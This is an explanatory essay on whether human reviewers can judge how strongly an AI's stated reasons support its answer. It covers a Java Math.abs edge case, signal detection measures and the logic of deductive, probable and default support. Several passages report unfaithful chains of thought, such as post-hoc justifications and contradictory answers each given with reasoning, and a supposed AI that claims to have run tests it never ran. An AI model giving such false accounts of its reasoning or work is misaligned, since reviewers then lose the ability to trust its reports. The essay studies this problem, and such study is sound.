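# Can human reviewers tell how strongly an AI's justification supports its conclusion?

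## What a reviewer of an AI's reasons has to judge

An argument offers some statements, the premises, as reasons for another, the conclusion. "The shop shuts at six and it is now seven, so the shop is shut" has two premises and one conclusion. Arguments differ in how strongly their premises support their conclusions. In some, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In others, true premises only make the conclusion likely, or make it reasonable to accept as long as nothing unusual is going on.

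A language model (a program that has learned from a large body of text to generate more of it) will usually give reasons when it answers a question about a contract, a medical scan or a piece of code. The reasons may be a short explanation or a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text the model writes before or with its answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) use "justification" to mean the reasons a user can see, excluding any steps the system keeps hidden. They note that people already treat such justifications as evidence for diagnoses, legal decisions and scientific claims. A reviewer is anyone who must decide, based on the justification, whether to accept the answer, such as a doctor or a programmer about to add the code to a product.

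### One function, three reasons

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system about a function written in Java, a widely used programming language. The function takes a 32-bit integer, which is a whole number between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647, and returns another. The system answers that the function never returns a negative number, and it gives one of these reasons:

- Every branch of the function (every path the code can take) returns an absolute value, that is, a number stripped of its minus sign.
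- 10,000 tests on random inputs gave no negative result.
- The documentation describes the result as a distance, and distances are not negative.

The answer is the same each time. A reviewer who reads it with the branch reason, the test reason or the documentation reason nevertheless has four separate things to judge:

- whether the answer is true;
- whether the premises are true;
- whether the premises support the answer, and how strongly;
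- whether the text reports how the model actually reached the answer.

Whether the answer is true depends on the function, not on the justification. A function that returns 7 for every input never returns a negative number, even if the model's reason for saying so is that seven is a lucky number. Someone can check whether the premises are true by reading the branches, finding the test log or opening the documentation. Support concerns what would follow if the premises were true, so a reviewer can often assess it before checking any of them, though rarely without some background knowledge. How the model reached its answer is a fact about its computation. The model may have reacted only to the function's name, `distance`, and composed the branch reason afterwards. The branch reason would then be a false account of how the model reached its answer, but it could still be an excellent argument.

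A reviewer can get some of these judgments right and others wrong, because they can usually check only one or two well and guess the rest from those. Someone who already believes the answer will easily find the reasons adequate. Someone who has confirmed the premises may think the review is finished, even though true premises can still leave the conclusion far from settled.

### What each reason entitles a reviewer to believe

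The branch reason is that every branch returns an absolute value, and absolute values are never negative. If both premises are true, the function cannot return a negative number for any input. The reviewer can therefore be as sure of the answer as of the two premises together. More test runs add little, so the sensible next step is to check the premises.

In Java, that check shows that the standard absolute-value method, `Math.abs`, returns a negative number for exactly one 32-bit input, −2,147,483,648, because the positive number of the same size does not fit into 32 bits. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal from the project that develops Java, calls this "an easy to overlook case" and adds a method that stops with an error instead.

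The reason based on tests supports a weaker conclusion, that negative results are rare, if they occur at all, among inputs like those tested. That may be enough for a function that sorts holiday photographs. If too much doubt remains for the purpose, the next step is more testing, preferably on inputs that random drawing would miss. Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative*, a warning in Google's checking tool for Java code, describes the failure of `Math.abs` on random integers as a rare edge case. Only one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs causes the failure, so 10,000 random draws have roughly one chance in 430,000 of including it.

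When the AI's reason is the documentation, the reviewer may assume the answer is right, since documentation usually matches code and a distance is usually zero or more. But this assumption only holds for ordinary cases, so it helps to look for signs that this one is unusual: a recent code change missing from the documentation, a "signed distance" that uses the minus sign for direction, or a convention of returning −1 when the input is unusable. Any one of these removes the reason to believe the answer, however well the description fits other functions.

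A programmer can read the justification correctly and believe nothing false about the tests, yet still take the wrong next step by mistaking the kind of support a reason gives. One who treats the branch reason as only an indication, and orders another 10,000 random tests, will almost certainly see no failure and will become more confident without learning anything about the one input that matters. One who treats the test reason as a guarantee will stop checking.

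### Faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that does not match what the program did. The judge wrongly believes she knows the basis for the prediction.

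Faithfulness also differs from support, and this second distinction matters more to a reviewer. In a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with an explanation's ability to give correct grounds for the answer, since those grounds do not depend on how the model decided. An explanation can have either property without the other. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out that a chain of thought may reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be incorrect. They call the other property "validity", meaning that each step is correct by the rules of its domain and fits with the other steps and the conclusion. (Logicians use the word more narrowly, for the relation between premises and conclusion alone.) *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for faithfulness, likewise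 tells its automated judges that a flawed chain can be a truthful record of flawed reasoning. But its instructions also list abrupt jumps in logic as a sign of unfaithfulness, so the two judgments are hard to keep apart even for people who try to.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further, arguing that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. If people understood the model well enough to compare its workings with the explanation, they would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in the input when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct outputs, even though none of the highlights would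 show what the model used.

This seems right for a single text read on its own, and the known cases of unfaithfulness fit it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models might answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", with reasoning for each. At least one of those chains cannot be an honest route to the answer, but a reader has to see both to notice. The test that Nwadike and colleagues propose also needs access to the model, because someone has to change a step that ought to affect the result and check whether the answer changes. For the Java function, one could alter the model's chain of thought so that one branch returns a plain difference between two numbers. If the model still concludes that the result is never negative, the branch reason probably did not produce the conclusion.

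Researchers disagree about how often chains of thought fail such tests. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which answers stayed the same after the reasoning was paraphrased, shortened or deliberately corrupted. They also cite the objection that many tests are too strict, because they count a chain as unfaithful if it omits any influence on the answer, even though that influence may have worked through the steps the model did write. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests are indirect, rest on different assumptions, and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

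A reviewer often doesn't need to know whether the stated reasons are faithful to how the model reached its conclusion. If the branches do return absolute values, the argument from them is as good as if a colleague had written it, whatever happened inside the model. Faithfulness matters when the reviewer wants to predict how the system will behave on the next function, or when a premise is itself a claim about what the system did, such as "10,000 tests gave no negative result." If the system ran no tests, that premise is false as well as unfaithful, and it gives the conclusion no support.

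Support is the only one of the four that a reviewer can hope to judge largely from the text, because the text contains both the premises and the conclusion. Whether people judge it well is an empirical question, and answering it requires a measure.

### Measuring the judgment

To test whether people can tell good support from bad, a researcher shows them arguments already known to be good or flawed and counts their responses. If the task is to flag every argument whose conclusion does not follow from its premises, the hit rate is the share of flawed arguments that a participant flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good arguments that the participant flags. If the task is instead to pick out the arguments whose conclusions do follow, a hit is a good argument correctly accepted, and a false alarm is a flawed argument wrongly accepted. Readers therefore need to know which task participants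 were given before they can interpret either rate.

A high hit rate proves little, because a participant can achieve it by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used in studies of perception, deals with this by separating skill from readiness to say yes. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set it out, each item leaves the participant with an impression of some strength, here an impression that something is wrong. Flawed items leave stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap. The participant flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold, the criterion. A lower criterion raises hits and false alarms together. What no change of criterion can do is reduce the overlap, and the measure of how little the two ranges overlap is sensitivity, or d′ (read "d-prime"):

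d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. A participant who flags 84% of the flawed arguments and 16% of the good ones therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A d′ of 0 means the participant cannot tell the two kinds apart.

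The participant in Stanislaw and Todorov's worked figure also has a d′ of 2, with a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. That participant is more suspicious than the one with rates of 84% and 16%, but equally discerning. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues classifying the same X-ray differently, and that differing criteria turned out to be part of the reason. They also cite research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Warning reviewers that AI systems make mistakes could easily have the same kind of effect, so that they catch more flaws but also reject more good arguments, without getting better at telling good arguments from flawed ones.

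Plain accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, mixes the two things up, and it does so worst when most items are good. Imagine 1,000 arguments of which 100 are flawed:

| Reviewer | Flawed arguments flagged (of 100) | Good arguments flagged (of 900) | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0 in effect | 90% |
| Flags one in twenty at random | 5 | 45 | 0 | 86% |
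| Suspicious reader | 93 | 279 | about 2 | 71% |
| Even-handed reader | 84 | 144 | about 2 | 84% |
| Trusting reader | 69 | 63 | about 2 | 91% |

The formula is undefined when a rate is exactly 0, but someone who flags nothing hasn't distinguished any good arguments from bad ones. The three people who read the arguments are equally good at telling them apart, yet their accuracy ranges from 71% to 91%, and two of them score below the person who never read any. When AI answers are mostly right, as they often are, reviewers who trust them more tend to score higher on accuracy.

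Zhu and colleagues make the same point about a rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time. To correct for this, they sort the items into right and wrong answers, split each group by whether a rater who saw only the answer judged it correctly, and average the accuracy over the four groups. The rater who accepts everything then gets a balanced score of 0.5, the same as guessing. They split by the answer-only judgment because a competent rater may not need the justification, and that rater's success should not count as evidence that the justification helped.

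Both measures have problems. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. That assumption is often doubtful, and yes-or-no responses cannot test it. A d′ also describes only one pair of classes. People might have a d′ of 2 or more for separating valid arguments from plainly bad ones, but a d′ close to 0 for separating a guarantee from a strong probability. The balanced score of Zhu and colleagues is based on whether the answer is true, so a programmer who can see for herself that a function is safe will count as a success when she accepts the answer, even if she also believes that 10,000 random tests prove it.

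## Guaranteed, probable and default support

To test whether reviewers can tell a guarantee from a strong probability, a researcher first has to know which kind of support each argument provides. Logicians define each of the three kinds exactly, and all three definitions compare cases, where a case is one complete way things might be. In the Java example, a case specifies what the code does, what the tests found and what the documentation describes.

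### Three definitions

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion is true in every case where all its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) calls this truth preservation. A valid argument can have false premises. For example, "All fish sing, and a trout is a fish, so a trout sings" is valid although its first premise is false. A valid argument with true premises is called sound, and its conclusion is always true.

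An argument can be valid without having a textbook form. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1995) gives an example about exam marks in *The Logic of Uncertainty*. If Mary gets a higher mark than John, and John gets a higher mark than Sue, then Mary must get a higher mark than Sue because of what "higher" means.

Probabilistic support depends on the conditional probability P(C | premises), the probability of the conclusion C given that the premises are true.

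P(C | premises) = P(premises and C) ÷ P(premises)

Probable support is measured within the cases where the premises are true, as the share of their total probability that belongs to cases where C is also true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* gives the example "Most Greeks eat olives; Socrates is a Greek; therefore, Socrates eats olives." It calls an argument strong if the premises make the conclusion likely, and cogent if the premises are also true.

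A conclusion can be highly probable given the premises even when the premises don't support it. Suppose 95% of the functions in a library never return a negative number, and an AI justifies the claim that a particular function never does by saying that its programmer's name begins with M. The probability of the conclusion is about 95% with or without that premise. To see what the premises contribute, a reviewer has to compare P(C | premises) with P(C), the probability of the conclusion without them.

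Default support means that the conclusion is true in all the most normal cases where the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) sets out the standard version, which Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor published in 1990. This version ranks cases by how normal they are, and a case where the premises are true counts as one of the most normal if no other such case ranks above it. If the only premise is that Tweety is a bird, the most normal cases are those in which Tweety is an ordinary bird, and Tweety flies in all of them.

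The ranking of cases by how normal they are must be consistent, so if one case is more normal than a second, and the second is more normal than a third, the first must be more normal than the third. The ranking also can't continue forever through more and more normal cases without reaching a most normal one. The logic sets no other requirements. Reviewers rank the cases using their background knowledge, so two competent reviewers with different experience can disagree about whether a premise gives default support.

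The most normal cases need not be the most frequent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example from Asher and Pelletier in which "birds fly" could still be true if a freak accident had left every surviving bird unable to fly, because the survivors would all be abnormal birds.

All three definitions concern the relation between premises and conclusion, whatever the person or system giving the argument intended and whatever premises went unstated.

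### Looking for a counterexample

A counterexample is a case where all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A valid argument has no counterexamples, so finding one shows that an argument is invalid. Edgington contrasts the argument about exam marks with one about a tennis competition in which everyone plays everyone. "Mary will beat John, and John will beat Sue, so Mary will beat Sue" looks similar, but Sue may beat Mary even if both premises are true.

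A counterexample to an argument's validity must have true premises and a false conclusion. A silent trout makes a premise of the argument about singing fish false, so it shows that the argument is unsound, but the argument is still valid. A failed search for a counterexample proves little unless it covers every case, which is sometimes possible. If the Java function were tested on every possible input and never returned a negative result, the answer would follow with certainty, provided the result depends only on the input. The 10,000 random tests leave more than 99.999% of the inputs untried.

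Arguments that give only probabilistic or default support all have counterexamples, so this test cannot tell the two kinds apart, and a counterexample is no objection to either. The word "most" allows for a Greek who dislikes olives. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock describes the old philosophical view that good reasoning must be deductively valid as thoroughly discredited, because it would rule out much of what people reasonably believe. In one of his examples, someone standing between two clock towers reads 2:45 on one, turns, reads 2:45 on the other, and reports that the clocks agree. The first clock could have jumped while the person was turning, but nobody would call the person careless for assuming it hadn't.

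### Adding a premise

Deductive validity is monotonic, which means that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when more premises are added. This is because every case where the enlarged set of premises is true is also a case where the original premises are true, and the conclusion is true in all of those.

Default support is non-monotonic, meaning that adding a premise can remove it. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we can presume that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, the most normal cases are those in which Tweety is an ordinary penguin, and ordinary penguins don't fly. Tweety is still a bird, but that no longer supports the conclusion.

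Conditional probability isn't monotonic either, since an added premise can raise or lower it. If an island has 1,000 birds, of which 950 fly and 40 are penguins, a bird picked at random flies with probability 0.95. Adding the premise that it is a penguin lowers the probability to 0, while adding the premise that it is not a penguin raises it to about 0.99.

The test separates valid arguments from the rest, and it also shows whether a reviewer who finds a conclusion false must reject a premise too. Pollock points out that nobody can rationally deny the conclusion of a deductive argument without denying at least one premise. If the function does return a negative number, something in the branch reason must be untrue. By contrast, someone who has seen many white swans and concluded that all swans are white must give up that conclusion on meeting a black one, but can still believe that the earlier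 swans were white.

Information that removes default support is called a defeater, and Pollock distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If the conclusion is that all swans are white, the black swan is a rebutting defeater, and so is a statement by Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white, even though ornithologists can be wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the premises do not, in these circumstances, indicate whether the conclusion is true. If Simon, a reliable informant, reports that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert's statement is no longer evidence that some swans aren't white. But Simon's report is no reason to think that all swans are white, because Herbert might have been right by accident.

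A rebutting defeater gives a reviewer some reason to reject the answer, while an undercutting defeater leaves the reviewer with the view they held before hearing the argument. Defeaters can also be defeated. In Pollock's example, the white swans support "all swans are white", and Herbert's testimony defeats that argument. Simon's remark then defeats Herbert's testimony, so the white swans support the conclusion again. Counting objections is therefore a poor way to review a default argument, because the outcome depends on which objections remain undefeated.

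An objector can also attack a premise, which argumentation theorists call undermining. Undermining is the only attack on a valid argument itself that can work. Evidence that the conclusion is false also counts against a valid argument, but only because it shows that some premise is false.

When two defaults conflict, the more specific one usually overrides the more general one, so what is normal for penguins overrides what is normal for birds. Pollock rejects this as a general principle and accepts it only for certain arguments from statistics. If neither default is more specific, there may be no reason to prefer either. Suppose Jones, who is reliable, comes into a windowless room and says it is raining. Then Smith, who is equally reliable, comes in and says it is not. Pollock thinks a person in the room should form no belief about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry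 on non-monotonic logic calls this the sceptical approach, in contrast to the credulous approach, which treats each conclusion as permissible and leaves the choice to other considerations.

It is harder to decide which other defaults a single exception should cancel. Suppose Tweety is a bird that does not fly. Birds normally lay eggs, but some systems of default logic can't conclude that Tweety does, because they apply no defaults about birds to a bird that is abnormal in one respect. Logicians call this the drowning problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning reports a growing consensus that nobody should "solve" it for all defaults. For example, birds also normally have strong forelimb muscles, and a bird that cannot fly may well lack them. Whether an exception affects another conclusion depends on whether the two have a common cause, and the statements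 "birds fly" and "birds lay eggs" don't contain that information.

### Chaining the steps

Most chains of thought take several steps to reach the answer. If every step is valid, so is the whole chain, no matter how long it is. But the starting premises may be doubtful, and it is useful to know how doubtful they can make the conclusion.

Adams and Levine, writing in 1975, define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false, so that u(A) = 1 − P(A). They state that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Edgington derives this in four steps:

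1. Suppose a single premise A guarantees C. Then no case with any probability makes A true and C false, so C is at least as probable as A, and u(C) ≤ u(A). It would be absurd to think "it is square" more likely than "it has four sides".
2. An argument with several premises is equivalent to one with a single premise, which joins them all with "and".
3. "A and B" is false only if A is false or B is false. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So u(A and B) ≤ u(A) + u(B).
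4. Adding further premises one at a time gives u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

Edgington also illustrates the third step with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, two statements with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 are both true with probability at least 0.7.

If ten premises each have probability 0.99, their uncertainties of 0.01 add up to 0.10, so a conclusion that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.90. In the worst case, no two premises can be false together, and the probability that all ten are true is 0.90. If the premises are independent, that probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If they can only be false all at once, it is 0.99.

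The bound on a conclusion's uncertainty can be much too high when an argument contains more than it needs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic and probability, the conclusion is "p, and either q or r", and the premises are p, q, r and an unrelated statement s. Their uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to a bound of 9/11. Leaving out s, which the conclusion does not need, lowers the bound to 5/11. A refined version of the theorem also gives q and r half weight each, because the conclusion needs only one of them, and this lowers the bound to 3/11. A reviewer can therefore ignore doubts about a statement that plays no part in the argument, and can worry less about a premise that has a backup.

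Steps that are only probable lose something every time. Suppose the premises are certain, and each of ten steps holds with probability 0.95 given the premises and all the steps before it. The probability that they all hold is the product, 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. By the fourteenth step it has dropped below one half. (The final conclusion may still be true if an earlier step fails, so 0.60 is a minimum for the conclusion, though the chain gives no reason to expect more.)

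The results of 0.90 and 0.60 come from different starting figures, so they don't show that valid arguments preserve certainty better. For a valid argument with ten premises at 0.95, the bound guarantees only 0.50. But in a valid argument only the premises add uncertainty, and checking them can remove it. A proof with 500 valid steps from two premises at 0.99 still gives its conclusion a probability of at least 0.98. When the steps are only probable, the conclusion is no more certain than the steps allow, even if a reviewer confirms every premise.

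Reviewers may also doubt whether a step that looks valid really is. They can treat "if the earlier lines are true, so is this one" as an extra premise and add its uncertainty to the rest. If a reviewer is 99% sure of each of 50 such steps, this guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely, even if they are certain of the premises.

The 0.60 also requires each step's probability to be conditional on "the premises and all the steps before it". For example, all penguins are birds, and birds very probably fly, but together these give no support to "penguins fly". The high probability is that of flying given that something is a bird, while the conclusion depends on the probability given that it is a bird and a penguin, which is 0. Edgington gives a numerical example about tennis. If Mary is 90% likely to beat John, and John is 80% likely to beat Sue, Mary's chance of beating Sue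 can be anything, including 0%. If the same figures describe who gets the higher exam mark, the argument is valid, and Mary must be at least 70% likely to finish above Sue.

The order of the steps also matters, as Ford pointed out in 2004 in work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-monotonic logic. A certain step can safely follow a probable one. If most As are Bs, and all Bs are Ds, then most As must be Ds. But if all As are Cs, and most Cs are Ds, there may be no A that is a D, as in the penguin argument. When a probable step follows a certain one, reviewers therefore need to re-examine everything that came before it.

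Pearl's sprinkler example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning, combines two rules that have exceptions. If the sprinkler is on, the pavement is normally wet, and if the pavement is wet, it has normally been raining. A running sprinkler is still no reason to conclude that it has been raining, because the sprinkler already explains the wet pavement, so the pavement is no longer evidence of rain. Mistakes like this are easy to miss in a chain of thought because each sentence is reasonable given the one before it.

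Default steps can be chained if each is checked against everything before it. Suppose the most normal cases where A is true all make B true, and the most normal cases where A and B are both true all make C true. The most normal A cases are then also the most normal cases of A and B together, so C is true in them. Logicians call this rule Cut. Unlike probable support, default support does not weaken along such a chain, so the tenth conclusion has the same default support as the first.

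### The lottery paradox

Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets, exactly one of which will win. For each ticket, the premise that it will lose is almost certainly true. Together, these million premises entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

This can happen under Adams's bound because each premise has an uncertainty of one in a million, and a million of them add up to 1, so the conclusion's probability can be 0. Adams and Levine note that the number of premises is essential. With only ten tickets from the same lottery, "none of these ten will win" is still 99.999% probable.

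The lottery paradox arises when someone treats highly probable statements as settled. Suppose a reviewer does this with every statement that is at least 99.9% probable. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the reviewer accepts that each ticket will lose. The reviewer then has to combine these statements and accept that every ticket will lose, even though one must win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a big enough lottery for any threshold below 100%.

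Unlike probable support, default support carries over to conjunctions. If B and C are each true in all the most normal cases, so is "B and C". "Every ticket will lose" would therefore have default support if "this ticket will lose" had it for each ticket, but no ticket has default support for losing. A draw in which ticket 7 wins is just as normal as one in which ticket 8 wins, so each ticket wins in at least one of the most normal cases. "Ticket 7 will lose" is extremely probable but has no default support. Conversely, in the example of birds grounded by a freak accident, the claim that a bird can fly has default support even though most actual birds can't fly.

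Pollock reaches the same verdict using defeaters. There is a good argument that ticket 7 will lose, and an equally good one for each of the other tickets. But if all the others lose, ticket 7 must win, so the arguments about the other tickets together provide a rebutting defeater for the argument about ticket 7. The same is true of every ticket, so all the arguments defeat one another, and nobody should conclude that any particular ticket will lose. It is still reasonable to conclude that each ticket is very unlikely to win.

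Edgington would give up the idea of acceptance instead. Sorting statements into believed, disbelieved and neither leaves out how certain a person is, which she argues is needed to explain and guide action. Two people may both believe there will be no storm, but only the one who is nearly certain takes the boat out. She sees no paradox in the lottery, because joining two nearly certain statements reduces certainty a little, and joining a million can remove it entirely. Her objection is serious, but people who review AI answers often have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to merge the code or send the letter, and then build on it. Theories of default reasoning are about when they may do so. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) presents cases that all the existing theories of this kind, including Pollock's own, tended to get wrong.

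The lottery problem also arises in software. Suppose an AI system reviews 1,000 functions and has good grounds for being 99.9% sure that each is free of bugs. Each verdict is reasonable, but if bugs occur independently, the probability that all 1,000 functions are bug-free is about 37%.

### Reading defaults as very high probabilities

Default support can't be reduced to probability above a threshold, even though "birds fly" sounds a lot like "nearly all birds fly". If we read "if A, normally B" as "P(B | A) is more than one half", or some higher figure, the rule Cut fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on non-monotonic logic gives an example. Suppose three quarters of vegans are environmentalists, and two thirds of vegan environmentalists avoid palm oil. Both figures are above one half, so Cut would let us conclude that vegans normally avoid palm oil. But the proportion who do may be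 exactly one half, which is not above the threshold.

Adams proposed a better definition, which Pearl later developed, that doesn't use a fixed threshold. A conclusion follows from a set of facts and defaults if its probability can be pushed arbitrarily close to 1 by making the probabilities of the facts and defaults high enough. This makes it safe to join conclusions with "and". For example, the total uncertainty of ten statements stays below 1% if the uncertainty of each is below 0.1%. The lottery is not a problem under this definition, because each ticket's chance of winning is fixed at one in a million, so the probability that it loses can't be pushed closer to 1 without changing the lottery.

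Lehmann and Magidor noticed that Adams's rules exactly match the rules for truth in the most normal cases. Logicians have since arrived at the same rules from other starting points, including rankings of how surprising each statement would be. This agreement is good evidence that the rules capture something real about default reasoning, whichever account of normality is best.

This reading is obviously weak as an account of actual defaults, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning says that the probability that an arbitrary bird can fly is nowhere near 1 in the required sense, and compares the assumption to the frictionless planes of physics. In Adams's version, irrelevant facts can also block a conclusion. "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" imply that Tweety flies, but they no longer do once we add that Nemo is a whale, because some assignment of probabilities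 makes Tweety's flying unlikely in just those cases where Nemo is a whale. Later versions deal with this by assuming that things are as normal as the information allows, but they still have the drowning problem. That problem can be repaired, but the conclusions can then depend on whether someone wrote "Swedes are normally tall" and "Swedes are normally fair" as two defaults or combined them into one.

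Another approach keeps the threshold of one half but applies it only when each case is more probable than all the less probable cases combined, as with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. "More likely than not" then obeys all the basic rules of default reasoning, because the most probable case is always more probable than the rest combined. A fair lottery is about as far from this condition as possible, since its million outcomes are equally likely. Treating a high probability as settled is therefore safest when one explanation dominates the rest. The risk is greatest when the remaining doubt is spread over many small, similar possibilities.

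### The Java function again

The three reasons for believing that the function never returns a negative number are harder to classify because `Math.abs` fails on one input, the smallest 32-bit integer.

The branch reason (every branch returns an absolute value, and absolute values are never negative) is valid but unsound. If "absolute value" means whatever `Math.abs` returns, the second premise is false, because `Math.abs` returns a negative number for the smallest integer. If it means the mathematical absolute value, the second premise is true but the first is false, because a branch that calls `Math.abs` on that integer does not return its absolute value. A reader who uses the Java sense in the first premise and the mathematical sense in the second will find both true, but this is a different argument, and it is invalid because the term changes meaning between premises.

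The answer may still be true. If no branch passes the smallest integer to `Math.abs`, the function never returns a negative number, and adding that as a premise would repair the argument. Before learning about the exception, a reviewer who was 99% sure of each premise would have been right to consider the answer at least 98% probable. Once the reviewer knows that one premise is false, Adams's bound allows any probability for the answer.

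The test reason gives probabilistic support, but how much depends on the conclusion. If one input in every thousand produced a negative number, the chance of 10,000 random tests all missing those inputs would be about 1 in 22,000, so the clean result is strong evidence that failures are not that common. But the system answered that the function *never* returns a negative number, and a function that fails only on the smallest integer would almost certainly have passed all 10,000 tests too. Someone who thought this function and a perfect one equally likely beforehand should move from 50% to about 50.00006% in favour of the perfect one. An even chance of hitting the one bad input would take about 3 billion random tests.

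The same caution applies to a standard example of probabilistic support, in which someone sees 1,000 white swans and concludes that all swans are white. The observations make it very likely that the next swan from the same place will be white. They support the conclusion about all swans much less strongly, because they fit the claim that nearly all swans are white almost equally well.

The documentation reason gives default support. In the most normal cases where the documentation describes the result as a distance, the description is accurate and the distance is an ordinary one. The warning signs already mentioned for this reason are defeaters of different kinds. A signed distance or a −1 for unusable input rebuts the answer, while a rewrite of the code that never reached the documentation only undercuts the argument, since it gives no reason to expect a negative result. Either a genuine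 log of the function returning −4 or a call to `Math.abs` on values that include the smallest integer would rebut the answer conclusively, though in the second case the answer would still be right for almost every input.

If the reviewer learns that the rewrite only renamed some variables, the undercutting defeater is itself defeated and the documentation supports the answer again. If the documentation proves to be wrong about something else, such as whether the distance is in metres or feet, the reviewer faces a small drowning problem. The error could be an isolated slip, in which case the documentation is still a reason to expect a result of zero or more. But the text could also have been copied from another function, and then there is no reason to trust it about the sign either.

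## Why the wording may not show the kind of support

A reader could classify the three reasons about the Java function because each had a known set of premises. AI systems usually leave some premises unstated. One might answer only, "The documentation describes the result as a distance, so it is never negative." This sentence fits two readings. One reader could make the argument valid by adding the rule that a function documented as returning a distance never returns a negative number, but that rule is false. Another could add the true rule that such functions normally don't return negative numbers, which gives the conclusion only default support.

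### Missing premises

A missing premise is an unstated assumption that a conclusion needs in order to follow. It is always possible to supply one. The philosopher Trudy Govier describes the simplest way in *The Problem of Missing Premises*: join the stated premises with "and", then add "if all that is true, the conclusion is true". She calls the added sentence the associated conditional. No case makes the stated premises and this conditional true and the conclusion false, so the enlarged argument is valid. The test reason for the Java function becomes:

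- 10,000 tests on random inputs gave no negative result.
- If 10,000 tests on random inputs gave no negative result, the function never returns a negative number.
- So the function never returns a negative number.

Some philosophers, called deductivists, hold that all good arguments are deductively valid, so an argument that looks weaker must be incomplete. On this view, reviewers would add the missing premises to every incomplete argument and then judge only the premises. In a textbook that Govier discusses, Stephen Thomas argues that this moves all the uncertainty out of the inference and into the premises, where people can examine it.

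Leo Groarke defends a similar policy, and *Logical Dialectics* (2002) sets out one of his examples. The argument is that 96% of adult Americans watch more than ten hours of television a week, and Davis is an adult American, so Davis watches more than ten hours. Groarke adds the premise that Davis is among the 96%. This helps a critic see what to question. If Davis has no television, the added premise is the one that fails.

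But adding the premise only moves the doubt from the step to the premise. Someone who knows nothing else about Davis was 96% sure of the conclusion given the stated premises. After the addition, the step to the conclusion is certain, but the same person is only 96% sure of the added premise. The added conditional doesn't help in the Java example either, since anyone who can assess it could have assessed the original step.

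Another way to make an argument valid is to weaken its conclusion, as Perry Weddle proposed, so that we conclude only that Davis *probably* watches that much television. Hitchcock, in *Deduction, Induction and Conduction*, replies that a hedge often isn't enough, because new evidence can defeat the hedged conclusion too. He uses a Canadian poll in which 47.4% of 1,043 people favoured negotiating special agreements with Quebec. If the sample was random, it supports 95% confidence that the national figure was within about three points of 47.4%. But if a rival poll of the same size, taken at the same time, found 43.2%, the probability that the figure lies in that range would be only about 80% on the two polls together, even though the original premises would all still be true.

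We could prevent this by adding a premise that no other relevant information exists, but Hitchcock points out that nobody could prove it. The most anyone can do is look for further information and report finding none, which is itself a less than conclusive argument. He would rather admit the weaker link in the original argument.

His reply has less force for computer programs, where people can sometimes prove the missing premise. For example, a programmer can read the code and establish that no branch passes the smallest integer to `Math.abs`. Adding a premise is worthwhile when someone can check it separately like this. If only the original reasons support it, adding it makes the argument look stronger without giving a reviewer anything new to check.

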